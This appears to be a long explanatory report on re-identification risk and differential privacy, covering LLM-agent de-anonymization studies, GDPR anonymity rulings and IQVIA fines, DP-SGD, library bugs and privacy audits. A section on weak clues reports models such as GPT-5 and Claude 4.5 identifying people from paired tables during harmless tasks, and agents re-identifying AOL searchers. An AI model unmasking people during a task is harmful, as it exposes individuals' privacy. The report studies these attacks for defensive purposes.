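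The paper uses an invented example to show what the reasoning stage adds. The target gave a movie 7 out of 10 and praised an actor in a rooftop fight among neon signs. One candidate gave it 8 and liked the visuals. Another gave it 6 and mentioned the same actor, the rooftop and the neon lighting. Both candidates' ratings are equally close to the target's, but anyone who reads the comments will choose the one who gave it 6.

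The study scores attacks by *recall*, the share of findable people the attack correctly identifies, and *precision*, the share of its identifications that are right. The main result is up to 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision, compared with nearly zero recall for the best older method, but results varied widely across the three test sets. The table uses a stricter standard of 99 percent precision.

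| Test set | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall of the Netflix-style method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users matched between a general movie forum and smaller ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users matched to their own posts from before a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

The movie test was hard because the attack could use only opinions about movies, and nearly half of the users had mentioned only one movie in both places. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for users with one movie in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more. Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from reasoning. Searching alone found 4.4 percent of the users at 99 percent precision.

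All three test sets probably make the attack look more effective than it would be in real use. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and two halves of one person's Reddit history resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in real use, but they argue that the rate of false identifications should stay the same, since a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about strangers.

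That rate matters a great deal if most of the people the attacker is looking for aren't among the candidates at all. The paper gives a formula for this:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match among the candidates, and TPR is recall. FMR is how often the attack picks the wrong candidate when the right one is available, and FPIR is how often it names somebody when there is no right one. The researchers estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, the attack still reaches 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision. Among a million targets, that would mean nine correct names and one wrong one. But they tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Even if the attack named nobody for those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, or about 600 wrong names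 alongside the nine right ones. The researchers therefore seem right to call their conclusion a conjecture.

### Weak clues in tables, searches and chats

In a March 2026 study, Ko and colleagues tested general-purpose agents on the Netflix data, giving them plain instructions but no purpose-built algorithm. With eight slightly falsified ratings per person, GPT-5 found the right customer among 1,000 in 99 percent of cases, and the older method did just as well. With only two ratings, GPT-5 did better than the older method, finding the right customer in 79.2 percent of cases against 56.0 percent (60.2 percent with looser date matching). Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method, at 53.3 percent.

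The study also revisited the search histories that AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of names. A web-searching agent identified ten people from 40 histories whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked those 40 out of about 1.6 million because they repeatedly mentioned places, jobs and unusual interests, so the result isn't a success rate for ordinary users. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they touched on private matters.

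In the tests with paired tables, Claude 4.5 often identified someone during a harmless task. GPT-5 did so less often, at an average rate of 13 percent, but its rate rose to 85 percent when the user asked it to find the person who appeared in both tables. A company can't rely on a model to avoid identifying people if any user can get it to do so by asking. The privacy-aware prompt reduced Claude's task completion only slightly on the harmless tasks, but much more when the user named a specific target. In that case, it cut Claude's identification rate from 98 to 3 percent and its task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45.

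The models in both studies date from 2025, so an attacker today can probably do better.

### Where removing names worked

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) report much more reassuring results for medical text in *The Text Beside the Image*. They ran 400 German hospital letters through 13 programs that detect names and other identifiers, and replaced everything that any program flagged. Only one of the 2,800 mentions of people remained. In a blog post with the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical text "has become very safe".

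The researchers then tried to work out whom each replacement name stood for by matching its frequency to a public list of common names, but they identified nobody. They also tried comparing the words that surround a person's name in different documents. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, this second attack ranked the right person first in 72 percent of cases before the names were replaced and 0.9 percent afterward, or 3.9 percent if the attacker could train on labeled examples. Random guessing among the 3,697 people would succeed 0.03 percent of the time.

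Nearly all the remaining risk came from names the detectors missed. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the success rate of the simpler attack rose to 5.1 percent. But replacing everything that any detector flagged also altered about 13 percent of the ordinary words in the hospital letters and 38 percent of those in the emails.

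The near-zero result for hospital letters is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The letters came from a collection already stripped of names, so the researchers had to insert invented ones. Even before they replaced these, the attack linked only 2.7 percent of the people, because most appear in just one document and discharge letters all sound alike. Maier and colleagues themselves attribute the result more to the collection than to the protection. They also did not have an agent search the web using the medical details, whereas Lermen and colleagues did this with forum posts.

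One of their tests used a language model to choose a masked person's name from a list of ten. When a neutral placeholder replaced the name, the model was right 34 percent of the time on public court judgments and 63 percent on widely copied news texts. On the hospital letters, which are not public, it did no better than chance. The model had probably been trained on the judgments and news texts and memorized who was in them. Realistic false names misled it, but an attacker who knows the method can swap them for placeholders.

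Most brain-imaging data also appears hard to trace to a named person. In November 2026 Pernet and colleagues published expert ratings of 34 kinds of it. The experts classed only the unaltered MRI or CT scan as identifiable, because software can rebuild a face from it and compare that face with photographs. They rated 13 kinds as unlikely to identify anyone. They called the other 20 "distinctive", meaning that a specialist could often tell that two scans came from the same brain but not whose brain it was.

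These judgments cover scans alone, without the age, sex or diagnosis that usually accompany them, and exclude people with visible abnormalities. Some measurements support these judgments. Pernet and colleagues cite a study that tried to match scans with the face removed to photographs. Matching succeeded 9.6 percent of the time with 157 possible people, 0.8 percent with 6,500 and 0.03 percent with 865,000. The LinkedIn attack weakened much less as the number of candidates grew. Its recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000.

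A forum history contains many independent clues, whereas a brain scan with the face removed has few features that could be matched to a photograph. The larger difference is that employers, schools and interests appear on millions of named public pages, while hardly any public collection links brain anatomy to names. Even if a brain is as distinctive as a fingerprint, a scan of it can't identify anyone without a named scan to compare it with. This protection can disappear without any change to the published data, so Pernet and colleagues advise reviewing their ratings as reference collections grow.

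### Nameless companies

None of these studies attacked company data, so what follows for firms is inference. Most of it points toward easier recognition.

A reader can work out which of eight chicken companies a row belongs to from three yes-or-no facts, if each fact splits the remaining candidates evenly. Picking one person from 89,000 takes at least 17 such facts. Suppose a coded row shows a plant in the Southeast, which leaves four companies. Its volume is above the median, which leaves two, and it sells organic birds, which leaves one. Region, size and product mix are also the details that make a benchmarking report useful.

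Annual reports, job advertisements and the knowledge of competitors' staff also contain named data to compare the rows with. Software that strips names from documents may also protect companies less well than people. In the Arabic texts that Maier and colleagues tested, the detectors found 88 percent of the words in people's names but only 61 percent of identifying words overall, so they missed a much larger share of the other identifying words, including the names of organizations and places.

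K-anonymity helps little in a pool of only eight companies. If the vendor blurs the rows until two companies look alike, each can recognize its own row and so knows the other's. With groups of four, a company can still narrow the source of each other row in its group to three rivals. The vendor could make all eight look alike, but then nobody could learn from the rows how plants of different sizes or types perform.

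Records are easier to identify when each company keeps the same code from week to week. A reader who can't tell which company a row belongs to in March may work it out in June, when one company closes a plant for repairs, and can then identify every earlier and later row with that code.

There are reasons to doubt that rivals can reliably identify a company from its unnamed records. A sales ledger lacks the prose that gave the language models most of their clues about people. A reader may confuse two processors of similar size that sell nearly the same products. A random guess among eight companies is right one time in eight, so a success rate also has to beat a much higher baseline. The most direct evidence that rivals recognize each other's rows is still the complaint against Agri Stats, which is untested and gives no error rate.

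### When European law counts data as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reduce the legal test to two questions: does the information relate to a natural person, and can someone identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used? If the answer to either is no, the data is anonymous. The answers may depend on who holds the data, so the same file can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another.

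In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data need not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to undo the coding. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The SRB argued that it therefore had no duty to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments. The court rejected this argument because that duty arises when an organization collects the data, and at that point the data was personal for the SRB.

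Whether a record is anonymous therefore depends largely on whose position it is judged from. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyzes them on its instructions, the retailer's position is the one that counts under the guidelines, so the agency can't claim that the records are anonymous to it. If a hospital gives coded records to a research institute that sets its own aims, the answer depends on the institute's own means of identification. Anyone assessing a press release must consider whether investigative journalists could find out whom it describes, since they are better at this than most readers.

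Under the guidelines, applying the test means checking whether a reader could isolate one individual's record, link it to other data about them, or infer something about them. The data is anonymous if none of these is possible. If one is possible, a closer look may still show that the data is anonymous, because a record can be unique without identifying anyone, like the distinctive brain scans. An organization that doesn't want to assess each recipient may use a simplified version of the test, which ignores differences between readers and so may treat some anonymous data as personal.

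The EDPB applied the same reasoning to trained models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if its developer can show that the chances of extracting personal data from the model and of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Storing numbers instead of records isn't enough to meet this test, which regulators apply case by case.

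The July 2026 guidelines use the existing definition, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would write a holder-by-holder test into the GDPR. Critics see this test as a loophole. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026) calls much of the criticism "politically understandable, but legally poor", and argues that if the law makes anonymization too unattractive, organizations will keep the identifiable data and process it under less transparent arrangements. The point about incentives is fair, but it assumes that regulators will check organizations' claims that their data is anonymous.

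### The IQVIA fines

Italy's privacy regulator checked a database that IQVIA, which analyzes health data for drug companies, had called anonymous. The database covered about a million patients of 800 family doctors. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026* (2026), decision number 710, fined the company's Italian subsidiary €7 million.

According to EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), each patient had one permanent code that linked their diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations over the years, along with their year of birth, sex and location. The regulator found that this made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients.

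A company that receives only coded records can still be held responsible for them, even though the holder-by-holder approach might seem to favor it. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) explains that IQVIA had commissioned the software that extracted the records, and paid for the doctors' practice software in return for their data. The regulator held IQVIA responsible from the moment the data left each doctor's computer. To continue, the company must find a legal basis and inform the patients, among other things, within 120 days. Otherwise, the doctors must anonymize the records themselves. *La replica di Iqvia* (Quotidiano Sanità, 2026) reports that the company reserves the right to appeal.

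France had already fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in 2026 over databases supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data*, note that IQVIA cited the SRB judgment in its defense. CNIL's *Health data* explains that the regulator still considered the records pseudonymous, because each patient again had a unique code attached to detailed information, and reasonable means were enough to re-identify people.

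A benchmarking vendor that gives each plant a permanent line number and attaches years of detail to it can make a company identifiable even without its name. The GDPR might help a farmer who trades under their own name, but it protects only people, so a chicken processor has to rely on its contract with the vendor, trade-secret law or competition law.

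## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy guarantees that the result of an analysis would have been nearly as likely if any one person's data had been missing. A reader who sees the result can therefore learn little that depends on whether that person took part. This limit holds even for a reader who knows every other record in the dataset, so differential privacy, unlike k-anonymity, doesn't depend on guessing what readers know. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim published their reconstruction attack.

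### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one *privacy unit*, which might be one record, one person or one company. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as computing a total and adding random noise to it. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

where e is about 2.718. The number ε (*epsilon*) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the output can't depend on the data at all, which is perfectly private and useless. If ε is 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely with someone's record as without it.

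Many systems use a looser version. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) defines it by adding a small term, δ, to the right-hand side. This term is roughly the chance that the limit fails. It has to be much smaller than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the looser definition with δ = 1/*n*.

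Systems also use different definitions of what it means for two datasets to differ in one unit. Some definitions add or remove a record, and others replace one record with another. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding one, so a system with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition may guarantee only ε = 2 when someone's record changes.

The formula also limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anna's record is in the dataset, or odds of 1 to 1. After seeing the output, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to multiply those odds by the ratio of the output's probability with Anna's record to its probability without it. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, so with ε = 1 the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73 percent.

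| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | An attacker who starts at 10% reaches at most | An attacker who starts at 50% reaches at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 88% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 99.2% | 99.9% |

### Noise for a count and an average

The amount of noise a statistic needs depends on its *sensitivity*, the most that one privacy unit can change it. A count of patients has a sensitivity of 1 because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1.

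The *Laplace mechanism* adds a random number x to the true answer, drawn with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity. Larger errors are exponentially less likely. Suppose the true count is 101 with Anna and 100 without her, and the hospital publishes 103. The noise must have been 2 if Anna is in the data and 3 if she isn't. With ε = 1, noise of 2 is e^(−2)/e^(−3) ≈ 2.72 times as likely as noise of 3, which is the largest ratio that the definition allows. Half of the published counts will be within 0.7 of the true count, and 95 percent will be within 3. With ε = 0.1, these errors are ten times as large.

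To publish an average, a vendor must also limit how much any one sale can change it. Suppose the average covers 1,000 sales and the number of sales is public. A single extreme price could move the average by any amount, so the vendor first sets a range, say $0 to $5 a pound, and moves any price outside it to the nearest limit. Changing one sale can then change the average by at most $5/1,000, or half a cent. With ε = 1, the published average will be within 1.5 cents of the true one 95 percent of the time. With only ten sales, the same protection would widen that margin to $1.50.

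The vendor has to choose the range without looking at the prices, because a range that fits the data reveals the highest price. The privacy unit in this example is one sale, so the guarantee gives little protection to a company that made 300 of the 1,000 sales.

### Later computation and repeated releases

Further analysis of a differentially private result can't weaken its guarantee unless the analysis uses the confidential data again. If the published numbers are almost equally likely with and without Anna's record, so is anything a program computes from them. This *post-processing* property makes differential privacy unusually well suited to learning systems. A language model that searches the web for matching clues can undo the removal of names, and a better model next year may undo more. But neither model can use a differentially private result to push an attacker's odds about Anna beyond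 the e^ε limit, whatever other data it has.

The losses from separate releases add up, however. If each of two releases can multiply an attacker's odds by e^ε, both together can multiply them by e^(2ε). A publisher who answers 100 questions about the same people at ε = 0.1 each reaches a total ε of 10, enough to multiply the odds by 22,000. A less pessimistic calculation, based on the fact that the noise is unlikely to help the attacker every time, gives a total of about 5.9 if the publisher accepts a δ of one in 100,000. Software called a privacy accountant tracks the total, or *privacy budget*. Losses from questions about separate groups, such as the residents of different towns, don't add up like this because each person affects only one answer.

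These rules block the reconstruction of records. Dinur and Nissim's fast attack on 10,000 people's secret bits works when the errors are well below 100. To answer 10,000 counting questions about these people with a total ε of 1 and the same δ, a publisher must add noise of around 370 to each answer, which is too much for the attack. The definition also rules out slower attacks. If the secret bits are like coin flips and the guarantee with ε = 1 covers a change to any one of them, no method can get more than about 73 percent of them right on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

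The noise mainly reduces the accuracy of statistics about small groups. Suppose a statistical office divides a total ε of 1 equally among 20 tables about the same people, so that each gets 0.05. Half of the counts will be off by more than 14, and one in 20 by more than 60. These errors are negligible in a city of 100,000, but they make the counts nearly worthless for a block with 30 residents. Adding noise to each table separately also produces contradictions, such as the blocks with more households than people in the 2020 census.

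### Training a model privately

A neural network learns from *gradients*. For each training example, the gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter of the model to reduce its error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The usual private version, DP-SGD, limits and blurs what each example contributes. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, set out one round as follows:

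1. Form a random batch by including each example with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute each example's gradient g separately. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to that length: g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up the gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

The second step, *clipping*, caps the length of each example's gradient at C, as the $5 limit caps prices. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.4 stays as it is, so no example can move the sum by more than 1. After the last round, the accountant combines the privacy losses from all the rounds. The random batches keep this total down, since any given example usually isn't in the batch.

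Because of the post-processing property, the guarantee covers anything anyone does with the finished model. A pricing model trained with differential privacy could answer a million queries without using any more of its privacy budget, whereas a database that answers queries from the records uses some for each one.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) reports that in large models the noise is larger than the gradients. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction each round and mostly cancels out, while the gradients point in similar directions from round to round. Larger batches help a lot because the same noise is spread over more examples.

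### Language models with a guarantee

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has a billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 rounds with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

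The privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A longer document spans several units. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. By the simple rule, a short document with seven copies has a weaker guarantee of ε = 14. The guarantee also doesn't cover the model's vocabulary, which Google built for its earlier models without differential privacy.

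| Test (percent correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Sensible continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google equates the loss of quality with about five years of progress, though some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe rather than from privacy. The model seems not to reproduce its training data. The researchers took about a million training passages, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

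In a blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". The memorization test supports this, but the formal guarantee is weaker. With ε = 2, an attacker who is 50 percent sure that a sequence was in the training data could still become 88 percent sure. Sinha and McKenna also say that protecting all of a user's text together is a better choice where data clearly belongs to users.

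The large drop on trivia is to be expected, since a differentially private model can hardly learn from a single document. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that such models also make up facts they haven't learned. They trained the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles from their titles, and checked its claims against the originals. On AI topics too recent for GPT-J to have known, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 percent after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9 percent before seeing the articles, so with ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing about these topics. The private models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts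 text, so a developer who checks only perplexity could miss the problem.

Most developers would start from an ordinary model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on confidential data, which reduces quality much less than using it throughout training. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on clinical notes. The model's perplexity (lower is better) rose only from 26.6 to 33.1 as ε fell from 6.37 to 0.22. It also predicted notes it had trained on almost no better than notes it hadn't, so an attacker could learn little from the difference. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protects all of a user's emails in the Enron collection together, with ε = 1. Privately choosing which public text to train on first lowered perplexity by about 13 percent compared with an even mix. But private fine-tuning does not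 protect people whose data the original model had already memorized.

### Large budgets and renewed ones

Organizations often choose values of ε that guarantee very little. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists a value of 17.14 for the file on persons in the 2020 US census, which means an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of up to 28 million. That limit applies to the worst possible attack on the whole file, and real attacks may achieve far less. But if the limit is that high, the protection depends on a judgment about what attackers can do, which differential privacy was meant to replace. Ted says in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that even values above 5 "don't look great".

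The same framework gives a much lower ε of 2.64 for each day of Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the simple rule gives a total of 79 over 30 days. The daily guarantee limits what the reports reveal about where someone went on a single day, but it gives much weaker protection to a commute repeated every weekday. A benchmarking vendor that renews its privacy budget with every weekly report has the same problem.

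Outsiders often can't check any of this. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more in industry than in academic research and that companies disclose too little about their settings. It reviewed 140 real-world deployments, according to its announcement, *New accepted paper*. Harvard researchers have since launched a public registry of deployments, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. The US standards agency NIST warns that vendors may promise their software makes re-identification impossible. No useful value of ε can guarantee that. The agency published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help buyers judge such promises.

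### Errors in the code

A proof that an algorithm is differentially private protects people only if the software implements the algorithm correctly. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers for both runs. It also forces every noise-adding step to return the same output each time. If anything else in the program still differs between the runs, the program is leaking confidential data that the noise hasn't masked. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the program's stated sensitivity.

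Some of the errors were serious. With certain settings, a method in the Synthcity library multiplied its noise by zero, so it published exact values. MOSTLY AI's software could analyze a column twice, using a privacy budget of 2ε, but report only ε. Other errors leaked facts that the developers hadn't thought of as data. For example, IBM's Diffprivlib built its list of possible categories from the records, so the list could reveal that somebody in the data had a rare diagnosis.

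Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX-Privacy, which Google used for VaultGemma. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that those libraries are free of errors, since an error may appear only with data that the audit didn't try. They stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there are probably more than the 13 they found.

Wang, Cui and colleagues found a subtler problem in DP-SGD itself. Many programs divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records in the dataset. Going from four records to five therefore makes the noise in every parameter a fifth smaller. This change is hard to detect in a single parameter, but an attacker can measure it precisely by comparing thousands or millions of them. In tests comparing datasets of four and five records, all four implementations leaked more than their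 stated guarantee allowed. They also cite an earlier audit of Meta's Opacus library on small datasets, in which the accountant's figure was about 1.2 and the measured leakage was about 2.5.

That earlier audit found Opacus's accounting accurate for large datasets. The new analysis contradicts that finding, but it is theoretical, because testing at that scale would take too much computing power. Developers can fix the problem fairly simply by making the dataset's size public and using the replace-one definition, or by using part of the privacy budget to publish the size with noise added.

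Even correct code accounts only for releases that pass through it. If a vendor publishes a noisy average and its sales team then emails a client the exact one, the privacy accountant doesn't count the email. An exact figure has no finite ε, so the combined privacy loss has no limit.

### Measuring the leak

Researchers can also test a guarantee by attacking it. They train a model many times, sometimes including a conspicuous planted record called a canary, and try to tell from the result whether the canary was there. The definition limits how well this can work:

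true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, an attack that raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time can detect the canary at most about 7.4 percent of the time. If it detects the canary 40 percent of the time at the same false-alarm rate, the true ε must be at least ln(0.40/0.01) ≈ 3.7, and the claimed guarantee is false.

Such tests also show whether a large ε overstates the actual leakage because the proof is overcautious. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audits of DP-SGD have often measured leakage within 30 percent of the proved limit, in some cases when the attacker saw only the finished model. So for the most exposed records, actual leakage is often close to the limit that ε sets, even when ε is large.

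Other audits detect almost no leakage. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated an ε of about 0.09 for a billion-parameter model with a guarantee of ε = 5. Ordinary records may leak far less than the guarantee allows, or the test may have been too weak to detect the leakage. A low estimate therefore can't show that a model is safe, though an audit can still show that a guarantee is false.

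Modi and colleagues' own method makes this harder to judge. It filters out records that look like canaries during training, which brings the measured leakage close to zero without changing the proved ε. They acknowledge that either the true leakage has fallen or existing audits can't detect what remains. A company deciding whether to contribute its data should therefore ask for the proved ε and treat a low audit score as supplementary evidence.

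## Which secrets does differential privacy leave exposed?

Differential privacy leaves exposed any secret that the results would still reveal if one unit's data were missing. For example, if a study of 10,000 people finds that smoking causes cancer, anyone who reads it will expect a smoker they know to be at higher risk. Smokers can't avoid this by staying out of the study, because the finding applies equally to those who never took part. This exposure is deliberate, since a method that hid the link between smoking and cancer would make the study pointless.

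A firm's sales mix also depends on many records. If 1,200 of a firm's 2,000 sales go to restaurants, changing one sale moves the restaurant share by at most 0.05 percentage points. A system that protects each sale with ε = 1 can therefore publish the share to within 0.15 percentage points 95 percent of the time, even if the firm regards it as a trade secret.

Other people's or firms' records can also reveal a secret. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with an infectious disease. Deleting that person's medical record doesn't hide the illness if the records of infected relatives point to it. Similarly, if five firms follow each other's prices closely, four of their ledgers reveal roughly what the fifth charges.

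### Protecting a price or protecting a firm

Suppose five firms each supply 2,000 prices between $90 and $110, and a vendor publishes the average of all 10,000. Before adding noise, the vendor has to choose the privacy unit.

If the unit is one price, the vendor needs to add very little noise. Changing one price from $90 to $110 moves the average by $20/10,000, or $0.002. For ε = 1, the vendor adds Laplace noise of scale $0.002, and the published average is within $0.006 of the true one 95 percent of the time.

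One firm, however, can move the average by up to $4 if all 2,000 of its prices change. Under a rule called *group privacy*, a guarantee of ε for one unit weakens to kε for a group of k units. The firm's guarantee is therefore ε = 2,000, which would let an attacker's odds grow by a factor with 869 digits. The actual leak is also large. If the firm's prices were all $1 higher, the average would rise by 20 cents, a hundred times the noise scale. If the other four firms pooled their prices, they could work out the fifth firm's average price to within 3 cents.

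To protect a whole firm with ε = 1, the vendor needs to add noise of scale 4. With that noise, the published average is off by more than $2.77 half the time, and it falls within $12 of the true average 95 percent of the time. A true average of $100 could be published as $88 or $112, both outside the range of the actual prices. If the firms' averages lie between $98 and $103, no firm can tell from such a figure whether its own average is low or high.

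The vendor could also choose a unit in between, such as all of one firm's prices to one customer. The table assumes each firm has 20 customers and supplies 100 prices for each.

| Privacy unit, protected with ε = 1 | Most it can move the average | 95 percent margin of the published average | Guarantee for a whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $0.002 | $0.006 | ε = 2,000 |
| One firm's prices to one customer | $0.20 | $0.60 | ε = 20 |
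| One firm | $4 | $12 | ε = 1 |

Protecting each customer relationship gives a usable average and limits what anyone can learn about a single contract, but it does less to hide a firm's overall price level. Four rivals who pool their prices could estimate the fifth firm's average price to within $3 from one report, and to within about 55 cents from 25 reports if no prices changed.

A vendor could truthfully advertise ε = 1 for any of these three systems, so the number means little to a contributor who doesn't know the unit of privacy.

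### Why few contributors make this hard

Collecting more prices from each firm doesn't make the firm easier to protect. If each firm supplied two million prices instead of 2,000, the noise needed to protect one price would shrink a thousandfold. But each firm would still supply a fifth of the prices in the average, so protecting a firm would still take noise of scale 4.

A narrower price range doesn't help either, because the margin of error shrinks only in proportion to the range. With n firms of equal size and prices that span a range R, the noise scale is R/(nε), and the 95 percent margin is about 3R/(nε). For five firms and ε = 1, the margin is 60 percent of the range in each direction. A 5 percent margin requires nε = 60, which means 60 firms with ε = 1 or five firms with ε = 12. Setting ε to 12 would let an attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 160,000.

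A better way of adding noise could improve these figures somewhat, but it can't remove the conflict between usefulness and privacy. An average over five firms is useful only if it reflects what they charge, and a strong guarantee for each firm means that it can barely reflect what any one of them charges. But in a study of 10,000 people, each person contributes so little to the result that hiding one of them makes it almost no less accurate.

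### When one contributor dwarfs the others

The five firms in the example are the same size, which is unusual. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) describes four shops that employ 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 people. A statistical office that counts at most 10 employees per shop would publish a total of around 30 instead of 1,020. If it raises the limit to 1,000, it has to add noise of scale 1,000 for ε = 1, which makes the total meaningless.

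The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has this problem with its quarterly census of employment and wages, which covers more than 10 million establishments. An establishment is a single business location, such as an ice-cream shop or the Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000 employees. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb and colleagues explain why neither the employee nor the establishment works as the unit of privacy. If the Bureau hid only individual employees, it could publish Disneyland's headcount almost exactly, although the resort itself gives only a rounded figure. Hiding the whole resort would ruin the region's employment statistics. The Bureau instead withholds about 60 percent of its roughly 3.6 million statistics, but this protects only against an attacker who has no outside data and can only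 add and subtract published totals.

Seeman and colleagues give larger records a weaker privacy guarantee. Their method splits each large record into pieces and adds enough noise to hide one piece. They use a variant of differential privacy in which the limit on privacy loss is ρ for one piece and k²ρ for a record with k pieces. If the pieces have at most 50 employees, a shop with 20 employees stays whole and has a limit of ρ, while an establishment with 150 employees becomes three pieces and has a limit of 9ρ. Disneyland would become 720 pieces with a limit of 518,400ρ, which is too high to protect it.

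The method works well for most establishments because they are small. On simulated data with a few enormous values, it reduced the median error to 10 percent, while fewer than 1 percent of records had a limit above ρ = 1. That limit is already fairly loose, corresponding to an ε of about 7.8 with a δ of one in 100,000. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) tries to make the guarantee weaken more gradually, for example by applying a function that flattens out at large values before adding noise. Webb and colleagues point out that some such functions leave small shops exposed. In their example, a reader can be almost certain that one business has five employees, while the estimate for another, with about 640, could be off by 330.

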